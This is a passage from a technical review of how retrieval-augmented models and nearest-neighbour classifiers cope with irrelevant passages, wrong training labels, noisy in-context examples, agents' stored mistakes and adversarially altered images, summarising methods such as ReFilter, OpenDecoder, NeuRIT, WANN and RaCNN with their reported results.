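| Llama 3.2 1B | 20.9 | 26.0 | 27.9 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 18.3 | 18.7 | 25.2 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.0 | 30.3 | 36.9 | 33.3 |
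| Qwen2.5 14B | 33.3 | 34.3 | 37.1 | 34.2 |

ReFilter's advantage over ordinary retrieval shrank with all four reader models when it had not been trained on the same kind of questions, and with two of them ReFilter did slightly worse. Some of the advantage in the third column may come from learning the expected answer format. ReFilter trained on general data beat ordinary retrieval by 1 to 3 points on five sets of biomedical questions.

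To test robustness, the researchers replaced 33% or 66% of the retrieved text with material from medical Wikipedia articles. ReFilter's score fell less than those of the other methods. This kind of noise is fairly easy to spot, since most of the questions are not about medicine. Removing parts of the filter gave mixed results. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, removing the gate lowered the average score from 25.2 to 24.4 but raised the HotpotQA score from 20.4 to 23.7.

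ReFilter took 280 milliseconds for a single question, while putting the passages in the prompt took 212. With 64 questions at once, ReFilter was faster, at 129 milliseconds per question compared with 159.

### Adding the retriever's scores to attention

A retriever gives every passage a relevance score, but the reader normally receives only the text. Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenDecoder*, use the scores inside the reader's attention layers, which determine how much each token influences the next word. An attention layer calculates a raw score a_j for each token and gives the token a weight proportional to exp(a_j). OpenDecoder changes this to

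weight of token j ∝ exp(s_j · a_j)

where s_j is a quality score for the passage the token comes from. The score combines the retriever's relevance score with two others, one from a language model that ranks passages and one from a model that predicts whether the search has succeeded. Mo and colleagues divide these scores by the highest one, so they run up to 1, and they set s_j to 1 for the question and instructions.

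If a token's raw score is 3, a quality score of 0.5 reduces its weight from exp(3) = 20.1 to exp(1.5) = 4.5. If the raw score is −3, the same quality score raises the weight from 0.05 to 0.22. The formula alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a poor passage counts for less, and the model has to learn to use the quality scores through training.

Another problem is that dividing by the highest score always gives the best passage a score of 1, however poor it is. The scores are therefore only relative and don't measure whether any passage is good. Mo and colleagues say that the model can rely more on its own knowledge when all the passages score badly, but after this division they can't all score badly.

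OpenDecoder was tested on five question sets with Qwen2.5 3B. In the "mixed" column, the reader gets the top five passages plus three less relevant and two irrelevant ones in place of the next five, as in OpenDecoder's training. In the last column, it gets ten random irrelevant passages. RbFT trains the reader to detect faulty passages and extract useful content, while AstuteRAG combines the passages with the model's own knowledge.

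| Method | Normal retrieval | Mixed | All irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained reader | 29.2% | 28.5% | 12.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 28.2% | 28.1% | 20.7% |
| InstructRAG | 29.5% | 23.9% | 9.1% |
| AstuteRAG | 30.0% | 26.0% | 15.0% |
| RbFT | 31.3% | 28.7% | 21.9% |
| OpenDecoder | 32.0% | 30.8% | 23.9% |

The paper calls this measure exact match, but the untrained reader scores higher on it than on F1 (29.2 against 17.4), which would be impossible if answers had to match exactly. The measure presumably counts any answer that contains the correct one. It is more informative than F1 because F1 penalises long answers. With normal retrieval, OpenDecoder doubled the untrained reader's F1 to 34.9 but raised its "exact match" score by less than 3 points, so most of the F1 gain probably came from shorter answers.

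When all the passages were irrelevant, ordinary fine-tuning achieved about 70% of OpenDecoder's gain over the untrained reader. With normal retrieval, fine-tuning lowered performance by 1 point, while OpenDecoder didn't lower it. OpenDecoder's quality scores did help, but this test favors them because a retriever gives random passages low scores. Distracting passages are the ones a retriever wrongly rates as relevant, so OpenDecoder might give them more influence.

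### Training selected neurons

Lee and colleagues looked for neurons in the reader that respond to relevant and irrelevant passages. Using about 400 HotpotQA questions, they measured how much adding a passage changed each neuron's activity, and how much that change affected the probability of the answer. They selected 100 neurons linked to relevant passages, 100 linked to irrelevant ones and 30 linked to both.

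NeuRIT trains the reader model in two stages. The first uses irrelevant passages and teaches the model to stop without producing text, changing only the neurons linked to those passages. The second uses a mix of relevant and irrelevant passages and teaches the model to extract the useful evidence. This stage also changes the three layers with the most neurons linked to irrelevant passages or to both kinds.

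NeuRIT raised Llama 3 8B's average accuracy on seven question sets from 60.1% to 66.3%, compared with 64.2% for PA-RAG. When the passages lacked the answer, it scored 25.8% on Natural Questions, while the untrained reader scored 20.4% and PA-RAG 20.3%. It also scored higher than both when the passages contained the answer.

The individual neurons seem to matter less than the layers. On five question sets, training the layers without the selected neurons in the second stage gave 68.2%, compared with 68.5% for the full method. Choosing the layers from randomly selected neurons gave 63.7%. The layers that NeuRIT chose were close to the end of the network, so training just the last few layers would help show whether the search for neurons is necessary.

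When used alone, the first stage lowered accuracy from the untrained reader's 62.1% to 61.2%. Lee and colleagues think it also suppressed useful evidence when good and bad passages appeared together.

### Do the gains carry over?

NeuRIT's gain held when the retriever changed. Lee and colleagues selected the neurons using passages from SPLADE, a learned retriever that matches weighted words, then switched to Contriever for the test. On five question sets, NeuRIT's lead over the untrained reader was 6.6 points with SPLADE and 7.0 with Contriever. Both retrievers searched the same kind of material, so the result doesn't show how NeuRIT would perform on unreliable web pages.

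The evidence on other kinds of noise is weaker. The 2025 survey *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* found no widely used benchmark for robustness to bad passages, so researchers usually create the noise for their tests themselves. The tests of ReFilter, OpenDecoder and Dong and colleagues' system all inserted irrelevant text. Success with random text doesn't show that a method can handle distracting passages, which are harder to ignore.

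*Injecting External Knowledge into the Reasoning Process Enhances Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) places the retrieved passages in the part of the output where a model reasons before answering. This improved F1 with both random passages and passages that contained false claims, but more with the false ones. The gains were smaller for a model that had learned to reason by imitating a larger one.

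Stronger readers also appear to gain less from special training. NeuRIT added about 6 points for Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 13B, which averaged about 60% without it. It added 1.5 to 3 points for three other models, which averaged 62% to 65% without it. All five models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

*Revisiting Robust RAG* (2025) comes closest to an independent comparison of several remedies. It tested adversarial training and different ways of choosing training passages on models of different sizes. The complex methods helped much less as the models became stronger. Strong models generalised well even after training on randomly chosen passages, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Simple fine-tuning may therefore be enough for a strong model.

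Most other comparisons come from researchers proposing a competing method, and older methods often do badly in them. InstructRAG averaged no better than the untrained reader in Lee and colleagues' main test, and did worse than it when Mo and colleagues supplied only irrelevant passages. RobustRAG, a defence against planted passages, scored 4.0% in that test. Researchers may put less effort into tuning a rival's method than their own, so these results could understate how well the older methods work. The original papers could overstate it for the same reason.

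Combining remedies doesn't always help. When Lee and colleagues added a reranker, NeuRIT's average rose from 66.3% to 69.5% and PA-RAG's from 64.2% to 68.0%, but the untrained reader's score fell slightly. Replacing the passages with summaries lowered NeuRIT's score to 64.0%, perhaps because NeuRIT had learned to extract evidence from full passages.

### Declining to answer

If the passages don't contain the answer, a model can say so instead of guessing. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a set of passages sufficient if it contains enough information to answer the question definitively. They found that the stronger models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did well when the passages were sufficient, but when they weren't, the models often gave wrong answers instead of declining. Smaller models often gave wrong answers or declined even when the passages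 were sufficient.

Declining whenever the passages are insufficient is simple, but it removes correct answers. Suppose the passages are sufficient for 60 of 100 questions, and a model answers 54 of those correctly. On the other 40, it gets 12 right from its own knowledge. Declining those 40 raises the share of its answers that are correct from 66% to 90%, but users get 54 correct answers instead of 66.

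Joren and colleagues therefore combined a judgement of whether the passages were sufficient with the model's own confidence. This raised the share of correct answers by 2–10% among the questions that Gemini, GPT and Gemma models chose to answer.

How readily a model should decline depends on the cost of a mistake. If a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs w and declining is worth 0, answering pays only when the probability of being correct exceeds

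w ÷ (1 + w)

The confidence threshold for answering is 50% when the harm of a wrong answer equals the benefit of a correct one, and 90% when the harm is nine times the benefit. A model needs reliable confidence estimates to apply this rule, but a convincing false passage can raise its confidence in a wrong answer.

Ordinary accuracy scores count a refusal as a mistake, so they don't show the benefit of declining to answer. NeuRIT's first training stage teaches the model not to answer from irrelevant passages, but its results on such passages count only correct answers. Dong and colleagues' system includes a rule for declining after its last search, but they report no separate results for it. A fair test of either would report how many questions the model answered and how many of those answers were correct.

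## Does retrieval help when training labels are wrong?

Retrieving labelled examples protects a classifier from wrong labels if the errors are scattered at random, because the correct labels near an input outnumber the wrong ones. This fails when similar examples share the same mistake. Even random errors can reduce the accuracy of language models that are given solved examples in their prompts, and the loss is usually larger when the examples resemble the question than when they are chosen at random.

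Between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in real-world datasets are corrupted, according to an estimate cited by Di Salvo, Doerrich and colleagues (2024) in *An Embedding is Worth a Thousand Noisy Labels*. This section covers accidental errors, and a later one covers labels that an attacker corrupts.

### How a vote cancels errors

Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes by a majority vote among the stored examples closest to the input, and all of those neighbours truly belong to the input's class. Someone has flipped 30% of the labels in the datastore at random. A single neighbour then has the right label 70% of the time. With 15 neighbours, the vote goes wrong only if at least 8 of them have flipped labels, so the chance of a right answer is

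sum from i = 8 to 15 of (15 choose i) · 0.7^i · 0.3^(15 − i) = 0.95

If the same number of wrong labels is concentrated in half of the regions, 60% of the labels there are wrong and the other regions have no errors. The vote is then always right in the clean regions but right only 21% of the time in the bad ones. If inputs fall equally often in both kinds of region, the vote is right about 61% of the time overall.

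| Neighbours | Errors scattered (30% everywhere) | Bad region (60% wrong) | Errors concentrated, average of bad and clean regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% | 66% |
| 15 | 95% | 21% | 61% |
| 51 | over 99% | 7% | 54% |

Adding neighbours helps in regions where most labels are right and hurts where most are wrong. A given number of wrong labels does the most damage when they make up just over half the labels in each region they affect. If 30% of all labels are wrong, they can then form a majority in nearly 60% of regions, compared with 30% if every label in the affected regions were wrong.

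### What the theory guarantees

Gao, Yang and Zhou (2016), in *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor To Random Noisy Labels*, analysed the two-class case without assuming that all the neighbours share one true class. Let p be the probability that an input truly belongs to the positive class, a the share of positive labels that flip to negative, and b the share of negative labels that flip to positive. The expected share of positive labels around that input is then

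p_noisy = (1 − a − b) · p + b

With symmetric noise, a and b are equal, and the formula becomes

p_noisy − ½ = (1 − 2a) · (p − ½)

Symmetric noise that flips fewer than half the labels shrinks a majority but doesn't reverse it. If 30% of labels flip, a neighbourhood that is 90% positive looks 66% positive. Given enough data and enough neighbours, the majority vote therefore approaches the lowest error rate any classifier could reach, at the same rate as with clean labels. The noise adds at most 2a ÷ [(1 − 2a)√k] to the error rate, where a is the share of flipped labels and k is the number of neighbours. For 30% noise and 100 neighbours, that is 0.15. A classifier that uses a single neighbour doesn't approach the lowest possible error rate, however large the datastore. If the classes don't overlap, its error rate stays at the share of flipped labels.

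The bound also has a term for neighbours too far from the input to reliably indicate its class. This term shrinks very slowly as the datastore grows if the vectors have many dimensions. With 1,024-dimensional vectors, like those of kNN-LM, a datastore a thousand times larger reduces the term by less than 1%. The theorem explains why voting resists random noise, but it doesn't guarantee a useful error rate for a real system.

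With asymmetric noise, labels in one class flip more often than in the other, which can change the result of a majority vote among an input's neighbours. Suppose 10% of positive labels and 40% of negative labels flip. If an input has a 30% chance of being positive, 55% of its neighbours will be labelled positive, so the vote will wrongly favour "positive". The same error occurs whenever the true probability is between 20% and 50%, but not outside that range. Gao, Yang and Zhou correct for this by moving the threshold. In this example, the classifier would answer "positive" only if at least 65% of the neighbours had that label. They prove that the correction works when the two flip rates are known, and they propose estimating the rates from the noisy data.

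Even asymmetric noise, in this sense, depends only on an example's class, so the theory doesn't cover an annotator who labels every poodle a cat. That example comes from *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN* (Drory, Avidan and colleagues, 2018).

### Scattered and concentrated errors in experiments

Drory and colleagues tested random and clustered label errors on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. When they changed 20% of the training labels at random, a neural network still classified almost 100% of the test images correctly. When they changed 20% in clusters of similar images, accuracy fell to about 80%. To create the clusters, they grouped the images of each class by their vectors and gave every image in one group the same wrong label. Almost all the training images near a test image in such a region have wrong labels, so the expected accuracy is 1 minus the share of wrong labels.

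With more than two classes, the right label wins if it has more votes than any other label, even without a majority. If 80% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are replaced with labels drawn evenly from all ten, the right label still has 28% of the votes, and each wrong one has 8%. In the experiments, accuracy fell noticeably only as this kind of noise approached 90%. When the noise always replaced a class's label with the same wrong one, the limit was about 50%, because beyond that point the wrong label outnumbers the right one.

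These results hold for ordinary neural networks as well as for neighbour voting. Drory and colleagues found that a network's output probabilities roughly match the shares of labels among the training examples near the input. With 30% of labels redrawn at random from ten classes, the networks gave the right class a probability of about 0.73 and each of the others about 0.03. Looking up neighbours may therefore offer little advantage over a well-trained network when the label errors are scattered. But Drory and colleagues stopped training early, before the networks could memorise the wrong labels. Voting could have a larger advantage over a network trained for too long.

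### Removing wrong labels before training

Neighbours can also help to clean a dataset. Bahri, Jiang and Gupta (2020), in *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels*, train a preliminary network and use its last-layer scores as each example's vector. They then discard every example whose label disagrees with the vote of its neighbours and train a new network on what remains. The final network retrieves nothing at prediction time, so this is not retrieval in the sense used so far.

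They tested noise rates from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, and reported the area under the curve of test error against noise rate. The figures appear to be the sum of the 11 error rates, so a perfect classifier would score 0 and one that is always wrong would score 11. In the results below, 5% of the training data had trusted labels, and the label errors in the rest were uniformly random. Fashion MNIST contains pictures of clothes, SVHN pictures of house numbers, and the CIFAR sets pictures of everyday objects in 10 or 100 classes.

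| Dataset | Network trained on all labels | Network trained on trusted labels only | Neighbour vote at prediction time | Filtering, then retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.75 | 0.69 | 2.72 | 0.40 |
| Fashion MNIST | 2.54 | 1.88 | 2.53 | 1.56 |
| SVHN | 4.95 | 3.52 | 4.64 | 1.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.74 | 7.00 | 6.34 | 5.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.29 | 10.22 | 9.17 | 9.57 |

Voting at prediction time was only slightly better than the network whose vectors it used, as one would expect if the network's output for an example already reflects that example's neighbours. Filtering did much better on every dataset except CIFAR-100, where it was worse than no filtering.

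However, the comparison gives filtering an advantage, because the vote relied on a network trained on all the labels, whereas the filter could use one trained only on the trusted labels if that network did better on held-out trusted data. This matters most at the highest noise rates, where the untrusted labels are nearly useless. On MNIST, ignoring the untrusted labels was enough to achieve most of the improvement.

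Filtering worked less well when wrong labels followed a fixed mapping between classes. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, it fell behind other methods under this noise because neighbours of the same class tend to have the same wrong label. In a simulation, Bahri and colleagues placed 100 wrongly labelled points on a grid among 100 clean ones and changed only the grid's spacing. Accuracy fell as the wrong points moved closer together.

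A filter may also discard correctly labelled but unusual examples. In *KNN-enhanced Deep Learning Against Noisy Labels*, Kong, Li and colleagues (2020) therefore keep the examples and replace suspect labels with labels predicted from each example's nearest neighbours. They repeat this several times, training a new network on the corrected labels in each round. One version uses only the examples that the network learned most easily as neighbours, since networks tend to learn correct labels first. The paper reports 76.78% accuracy on Clothing1M, a large clothing dataset with real labelling errors.

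### Learning similarity from wrong labels

The vote in Bahri and colleagues' experiment used vectors from a network trained on the wrong labels. Di Salvo and colleagues instead take vectors from DINOv2, an image model trained on 142 million unlabelled images, so wrong labels in the datastore can affect the vote but not the choice of neighbours.

The WANN method gives each stored label a reliability score, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest neighbourhood, between 11 and 51 examples, whose vote agrees with the label. If no neighbourhood agrees, the score is 1/51. To classify a new image, WANN uses the neighbourhood size of the nearest stored image and weights each neighbour's vote by its reliability. For example, if 6 of 11 neighbours have the same wrong label, each with a score of 1/51, and the other 5 have the right label, each with a score of 1/11, the wrong votes add up to 0.12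 and the right ones to 0.45. WANN therefore chooses the right label, although most of the neighbours have the wrong one.

Di Salvo and colleagues report that WANN beat output layers trained on the same vectors, including layers trained with methods that resist label noise. The shared vectors make this stronger evidence for voting at prediction time. But the reliability score can't detect errors concentrated among similar examples. A poodle labelled "cat" among other poodles labelled "cat" gets the highest score because its label matches its neighbours' labels.

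The quality of the vectors matters a lot. WANN scored 91.7% on CIFAR-100 with vectors from DINOv2 and 60.3% with vectors from ResNet50, an older network.

Training the similarity measure on wrong labels can make retrieval much less accurate. Dereka, Karpukhin and Kolesnikov (2022), in *Deep Image Retrieval is not Robust to Label Noise*, trained networks to find pictures of the same product or person and compared them with a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The retrieval scores measure how often the most similar image had the right label.

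| Task | Clean training labels | 5% replaced at random | 10% replaced at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | 67.3% | 66.4% | 65.8% |
| Clothing retrieval (InShop) | 84.6% | 74.7% | 72.7% |
| Product retrieval (SOP) | 63.5% | 60.7% | 58.8% |
| Face retrieval (LFW) | 67.2% | about 0% | about 0% |

All four networks learned from wrong labels, so that alone can't explain why retrieval suffered more. Dereka and colleagues suggest that retrieval suffered more because its test uses products or people that were absent from the training data, while the classifier is tested on the same classes it was trained on. They did not test this explanation separately. The tasks also used different training objectives and starting weights, and the collapse on faces may be specific to that set-up.

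When label errors affected the similarity measure, scattered errors did more harm than errors confined to a few classes, the opposite of the result for voting. With 5% of InShop's labels wrong, performance fell by about 10 points when the errors were spread over all the data, but by only about 2 when they were confined to the largest classes. A plausible reason is that a network can learn what makes two garments similar from the classes that remain clean, and scattering the errors leaves fewer of those.

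### Wrong answers among the examples in a prompt

A language model can learn a task from solved examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and a retriever often chooses the examples. The model processes a wrong stored answer as text, much as it would a false passage, rather than counting it as a vote. Unlike the passage, the example concerns a different question from the one being asked.

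Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, corrupted the examples for six tasks that require a written answer, including question answering and writing code. They either replaced answers with unrelated ones or had GPT-4 write wrong answers that suited the question. In one case with an unrelated answer, an example asked for the smallest unit of an organ and gave the answer "Earth". Llama 2 7B then answered "Earth" to a similar question about the smallest unit of living things.

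The table compares examples picked at random with those most similar to the question. The "all tasks" columns are averages of the six tasks' scores. GeoQuery is a task of writing database queries about geography.

| Wrong answers in the datastore | All tasks, random examples | All tasks, similar examples | GeoQuery, random examples | GeoQuery, similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 42.6 | 28.0 | 44.2 |
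| 20% unrelated | 30.6 | 33.8 | 23.2 | 27.3 |
| 40% unrelated | 22.4 | 25.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 |
| 60% unrelated | 14.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 | 10.0 |
| 60% plausible | 27.3 | 30.1 | 26.3 | 34.9 |

Wrong labels lowered scores more when examples were chosen by similarity than when they were chosen at random. When 60% of the answers were unrelated, the average score fell by 27 points with similar examples and by 21 with random ones. Similar examples still scored slightly better on average, but their lead shrank from nearly 7 points to 1, and on GeoQuery they did worse than random ones. Their advantage on GeoQuery presumably comes from queries that the model can copy with small changes, so it disappears when those queries are wrong.

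With noisy answers, eight examples generally gave lower scores than two, so the extra examples didn't cancel the errors. In a vote, extra neighbours can cancel errors because several may share the right label, but the right answer to a new question often appears in none of the examples. The model may learn from the errors that answers need not fit their questions. Plausible wrong answers do less harm, perhaps because they still show what kind of answer the task requires.

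Random errors matter less in classification. Gao, Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-Neo 2.7B on judging sentiment and sorting news by topic. Wrong labels hardly affected accuracy with random examples but reduced it considerably with examples similar to the input. In *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored about 89.5% on the sentiment dataset SST-2 whether the labels were true, guessed by the model or shuffled at random. The paper's method selects examples by their estimated effect on the model's output, so careful selection doesn't always make a model more sensitive to wrong labels. A model that already understands the task may need the examples mainly to learn the format.

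*Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) also found that transformers had a high tolerance for wrong labels in controlled experiments on two-class problems. The models answered new queries correctly when 20% of the example labels were flipped, and in some settings still did well with 40% flipped, even though they had also memorised the wrong labels.

Similar examples can hurt performance even when their labels are correct. *Don't Take Things Out of Context* (2025) reports that, when examples include worked reasoning, choosing the most similar ones was sometimes clearly worse than choosing at random. Some of the harm in noisy prompts may therefore come from similar examples distracting the model.

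### Repairing the examples

Gao, Zhang and colleagues propose local perplexity ranking to deal with wrong labels. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, is usually higher for wrong answers than for correct ones, but it is also higher for hard questions. The method so compares each selected example with its four nearest neighbours in the datastore, which should be about equally hard. If the example is among those with higher perplexity in this group, the method replaces it with the closest neighbour that has lower perplexity.

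With 60% unrelated answers, this raised the average score for similar examples from 15.4 to 26.9. On clean data, it lowered the score by only half a point. But the method assumes that most neighbours are correct. On the four tasks that don't involve code, its gain fell from about 10 points at 60% noise to less than 1 at 90%. The researchers scattered the errors at random, so they didn't test groups of similar questions with the same mistake. Such groups should make the method fail at a much lower overall error rate. The models all date from 2023 or earlier, and stronger ones may be better at recognising an answer like "Earth" as a mistake.

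*Unraveling Indirect In-Context Learning Using Influence Functions* (2025) estimates how each stored example affects a model's errors on validation data and removes suspicious examples before the similarity search. *Context Parametrization with Compositional Adapters* (2025) converts the examples into small sets of additional weights and sums them. When two or four of 16 examples had flipped labels on the exam benchmark MMLU, an 8-billion-parameter Llama lost less accuracy with this method than with the examples in its prompt.

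### Agents that store their own mistakes

Some AI agents save each completed task and retrieve similar ones as examples for later tasks, so their datastore fills with unchecked answers. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested three such agents, most often using GPT-4o-mini. Each agent started with 100 or 180 stored examples. The researchers then compared storing nothing more, storing every completed task, storing only tasks that a language model judged good, and storing only tasks whose results matched the known correct answer.

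| Agent | Nothing added | Everything added | Model-approved tasks added | Correct tasks added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records | 16.9% | 13.0% | 31.4% | 38.9% |
| Driving | 40.5% | 32.5% | 37.0% | 50.9% |
| Network intrusion | 60.3% | 60.0% | 60.7% | 63.3% |

Compared with storing nothing, storing every result made two agents worse and made almost no difference for the third. Storing only correct results worked best for all three, but this required an answer key that an agent in real use wouldn't have. The language model's judgement was a good substitute for the answer key in the medical records task but not in the driving task.

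The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output followed the stored output. Errors in such a memory are therefore likely to be concentrated, because an agent that fails at one kind of task stores those failures next to each other and retrieves them for later tasks of that kind. Xiong and colleagues did not compare retrieving similar tasks with selecting tasks at random, so their results don't show how much of the damage comes from the similarity.

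Errors can last even longer when agents write general lessons from their past tasks. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes an error that affects later behaviour from one that also enters a newly written lesson. Once an error is in a lesson, deleting the original faulty record would no longer remove it.

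## Do retrieved examples protect against adversarially altered inputs?

Retrieving real examples protects image classifiers fairly well against attackers who don't account for the retrieval, but much less against attackers who do. Most of the evidence dates from 2018 to 2022. Language models that retrieve examples for their prompts have been tested less, but the tests suggest that retrieval helps when the attacker alters the question and can hurt when the attacker alters the examples.

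An adversarial input, unlike an accidental misspelling, comes from a deliberate search for a harmful change. Tests that use a weak search miss some of these changes, which has repeatedly made retrieval defences look stronger than they are.

### Swapping an altered image for real ones

An attacker who can inspect a classifier usually follows the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel so that the classifier's error grows. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in that direction:

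altered image = image + ε · sign(gradient of the error)

An iterative version, iFGSM, takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) also restarts from random points and keeps the total change within a limit.

The retrieval defences rest on the hypothesis that such small changes work because they may push an image just outside the image manifold, the tiny part of all possible pixel patterns that real photographs occupy. A network trained on photographs has seen no examples from outside this region. A system could therefore replace the suspicious image with a combination of nearby real ones, on which the network is more reliable. This works only if the system still retrieves the right neighbours for the altered image, and it doesn't protect against altered images that remain inside the region.

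### RaCNN

Zhao and Cho (2018), in *Retrieval-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Improved Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, built this idea into a classifier called RaCNN. A separate, already trained network turns the input into a feature vector, and the retriever fetches the K stored images with the closest vectors. RaCNN then scores each neighbour by how well its features match the input's, using a comparison that it learns in training. If s_k is the score of neighbour k and v_k its feature vector, RaCNN computes

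w_k = exp(s_k) ÷ [sum of exp(s_j) over the K neighbours]

new features = sum of w_k · v_k

Three neighbours with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would get weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. The final layers classify the weighted average of the neighbours' features and never receive the altered image's own features. Since the weights are positive and add up to 1, this average lies between the features of real images. An attacker can change the answer only by changing which images the retriever returns or how they are weighted.

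The final layers could still misclassify an unfamiliar mixture of real features. Zhao and Cho therefore added local mixup, a training method that mixes the neighbours' features in random proportions and has the classifier learn to predict their labels in the same proportions. For example, a mixture of 60% cat and 40% dog should produce probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

The results below are for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, with the training images as the datastore. Here the attacker also targets the features used for retrieval. Each column gives accuracy under one attack, in the strongest version that Zhao and Cho list. DeepFool, the third attack, searches for the smallest change that flips a classifier's answer.

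| Classifier | Unaltered | FGSM | iFGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 85.15% | 4.22% | 2.59% | 0.34% |
| RaCNN, 5 neighbours | 72.57% | 24.55% | 45.46% | 60.96% |
| RaCNN, 5 neighbours, mixup | 75.60% | 28.11% | 48.12% | 63.55% |
| RaCNN, 10 neighbours | 79.52% | 33.77% | 55.27% | 71.14% |
| RaCNN, 10 neighbours, mixup | 80.80% | 33.47% | 54.36% | 71.26% |

With 10 neighbours and mixup, RaCNN lost about 4 points on unaltered images and gained about 52 under the iterative attack (iFGSM). Using more neighbours helped more than mixup did. The FGSM and iFGSM results aren't directly comparable, because the attacks changed the images by different amounts. The distances Zhao and Cho report imply that a typical pixel changed by about 0.9% of its range under iFGSM and 2% under FGSM.

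RaCNN also improved accuracy on SVHN, a set of house-number images, from an ordinary network's 11% to 66% under the strongest iFGSM attack. The gain was smaller on ImageNet, where the share of images with the right class among the top five guesses rose from 1.8% to 17.7% under the strongest iFGSM attack. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, RaCNN scored 77.7% on this measure, compared with 89.0% for the ordinary network.

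Zhao and Cho attribute most of the protection to the retriever. They found that most of the images retrieved for an altered picture of a fish still showed fish, though the species sometimes changed.

### How hard did the attackers try?

These attacks were weaker than they may appear. To target the retrieval features, Zhao and Cho attached an ordinary classifier to them, created images that fooled that classifier, and gave those images to RaCNN. The attacks did not account for how RaCNN weights its neighbours or classifies their average. This probably explains the results in the DeepFool column, since DeepFool stops as soon as the ordinary classifier makes a mistake, and such a small change may not affect RaCNN.

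In Zhao and Cho's other setting, the attacker could use everything in RaCNN except the retriever and the datastore. They report that this direct attack did considerably more damage on CIFAR-10 than the one in the table. They didn't try attacking the retriever and the rest of the network together.

RaCNN resisted Boundary, an attack that uses only the classifier's final decisions. Boundary starts from a heavily altered image that the classifier already gets wrong, and gradually moves it closer to the original. It needs no gradients, so a lack of gradients can't explain RaCNN's resistance to it. However, there could still be a small harmful change that this attack failed to find.

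### Searching 50 billion images

In *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search*, Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019) applied the same idea with a far larger datastore and no extra training. They used ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, to compute class probabilities for every stored image in advance. For each new image, their system finds the 50 nearest stored images and averages their probabilities, without classifying the new image itself.

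Some neighbours belong to none of the ImageNet classes, and the network is usually unsure about them. The best version of the defence therefore gives each neighbour a weight based on the network's confidence:

weight = sum over the next 20 classes of (p_top − p_class)³

Here p_top is the probability of the neighbour's most likely class, and p_class is the probability of each of the 20 classes ranked below it. Suppose the network gives one neighbour's top class 90% and another's 30%, and in both cases spreads the rest evenly over the next 20 classes. The first neighbour then counts about 39 times as much as the second.

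Dubey and colleagues used PGD to alter ImageNet photographs, with a total change equal to 6% of the image's magnitude. In their grey-box setting, the attacker designs the changes on the same ResNet-50 that the defence uses. In the black-box setting, the attacker uses a smaller network, ResNet-18. The attacker does not know about the lookup in either setting.

| Datastore | Unaltered | Grey-box | Black-box |
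|---|---|---|---|
| None (ResNet-50 alone) | 76.1% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| 1.3 million ImageNet training images | 47.1% | 28.6% | 31.2% |
| 100 million Flickr images | 61.3% | 30.9% | 39.5% |
| 1 billion images with relevant hashtags | 68.1% | 46.2% | 58.7% |
| 50 billion random images | 67.6% | 42.7% | 49.1% |

A datastore of one billion images with hashtags related to the ImageNet classes worked better than the largest datastore, which held 50 billion random images. The larger one also used more heavily compressed vectors, which may have lowered its accuracy. At equal size, choosing images by hashtag added 1 to 4 points. Each doubling of the datastore added a roughly constant number of points.

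The datastore confound from earlier sections applies here too. Searching only the network's own training images raised grey-box accuracy by about 25 points but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 29. Most of the defence's practical value came from web images that ResNet-50 had never trained on, and Dubey and colleagues didn't test a network that had trained on them.

They also ran RaCNN with a ResNet-18 in the grey-box setting, where it scored 25.9%. Averaging several crops of the image, which needs no datastore, scored 45.6%, nearly as much as the best lookup. In the black-box setting, a method that rebuilds the image from small patches of other images beat the lookup, 61.8% to 58.7%, although it got only 41.4% of unaltered images right.

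### When the attacker knows about the datastore

Dubey and colleagues then designed attacks on their own defence. The stronger attack ignores the classifier and changes the pixels to move the image's feature vector away from those of its neighbours, so the retriever returns the wrong images. The defence broke down when the attacker had access to the network and the whole datastore.

The defence held up better when the attacker had to use a different datastore. In one test, the attacker and the defender each had 500 million images, and the researchers varied how many images the two sets shared. Accuracy fell quickly as the overlap grew, but the defence still worked when the overlap was small. Dubey and colleagues argue that hundreds of millions of images are hard to steal, while acknowledging that security through secrecy fails once an attacker has everything.

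Keeping the datastore secret may protect less than this test suggests. The attack used the neighbours only as points to move away from, and an attacker could instead move away from the original image's own vector, which requires no datastore. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) notes that an attacker can disrupt an image search without access to the searched collection. In its examples, changing each pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels made two image-comparison models retrieve unrelated pictures, while a version of CLIP trained to resist such changes still retrieved suitable ones. These examples cover only a few pictures and do not test a classifier, but they suggest that the network producing the vectors matters more than the secrecy of the collection.

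### Why hidden gradients can mislead

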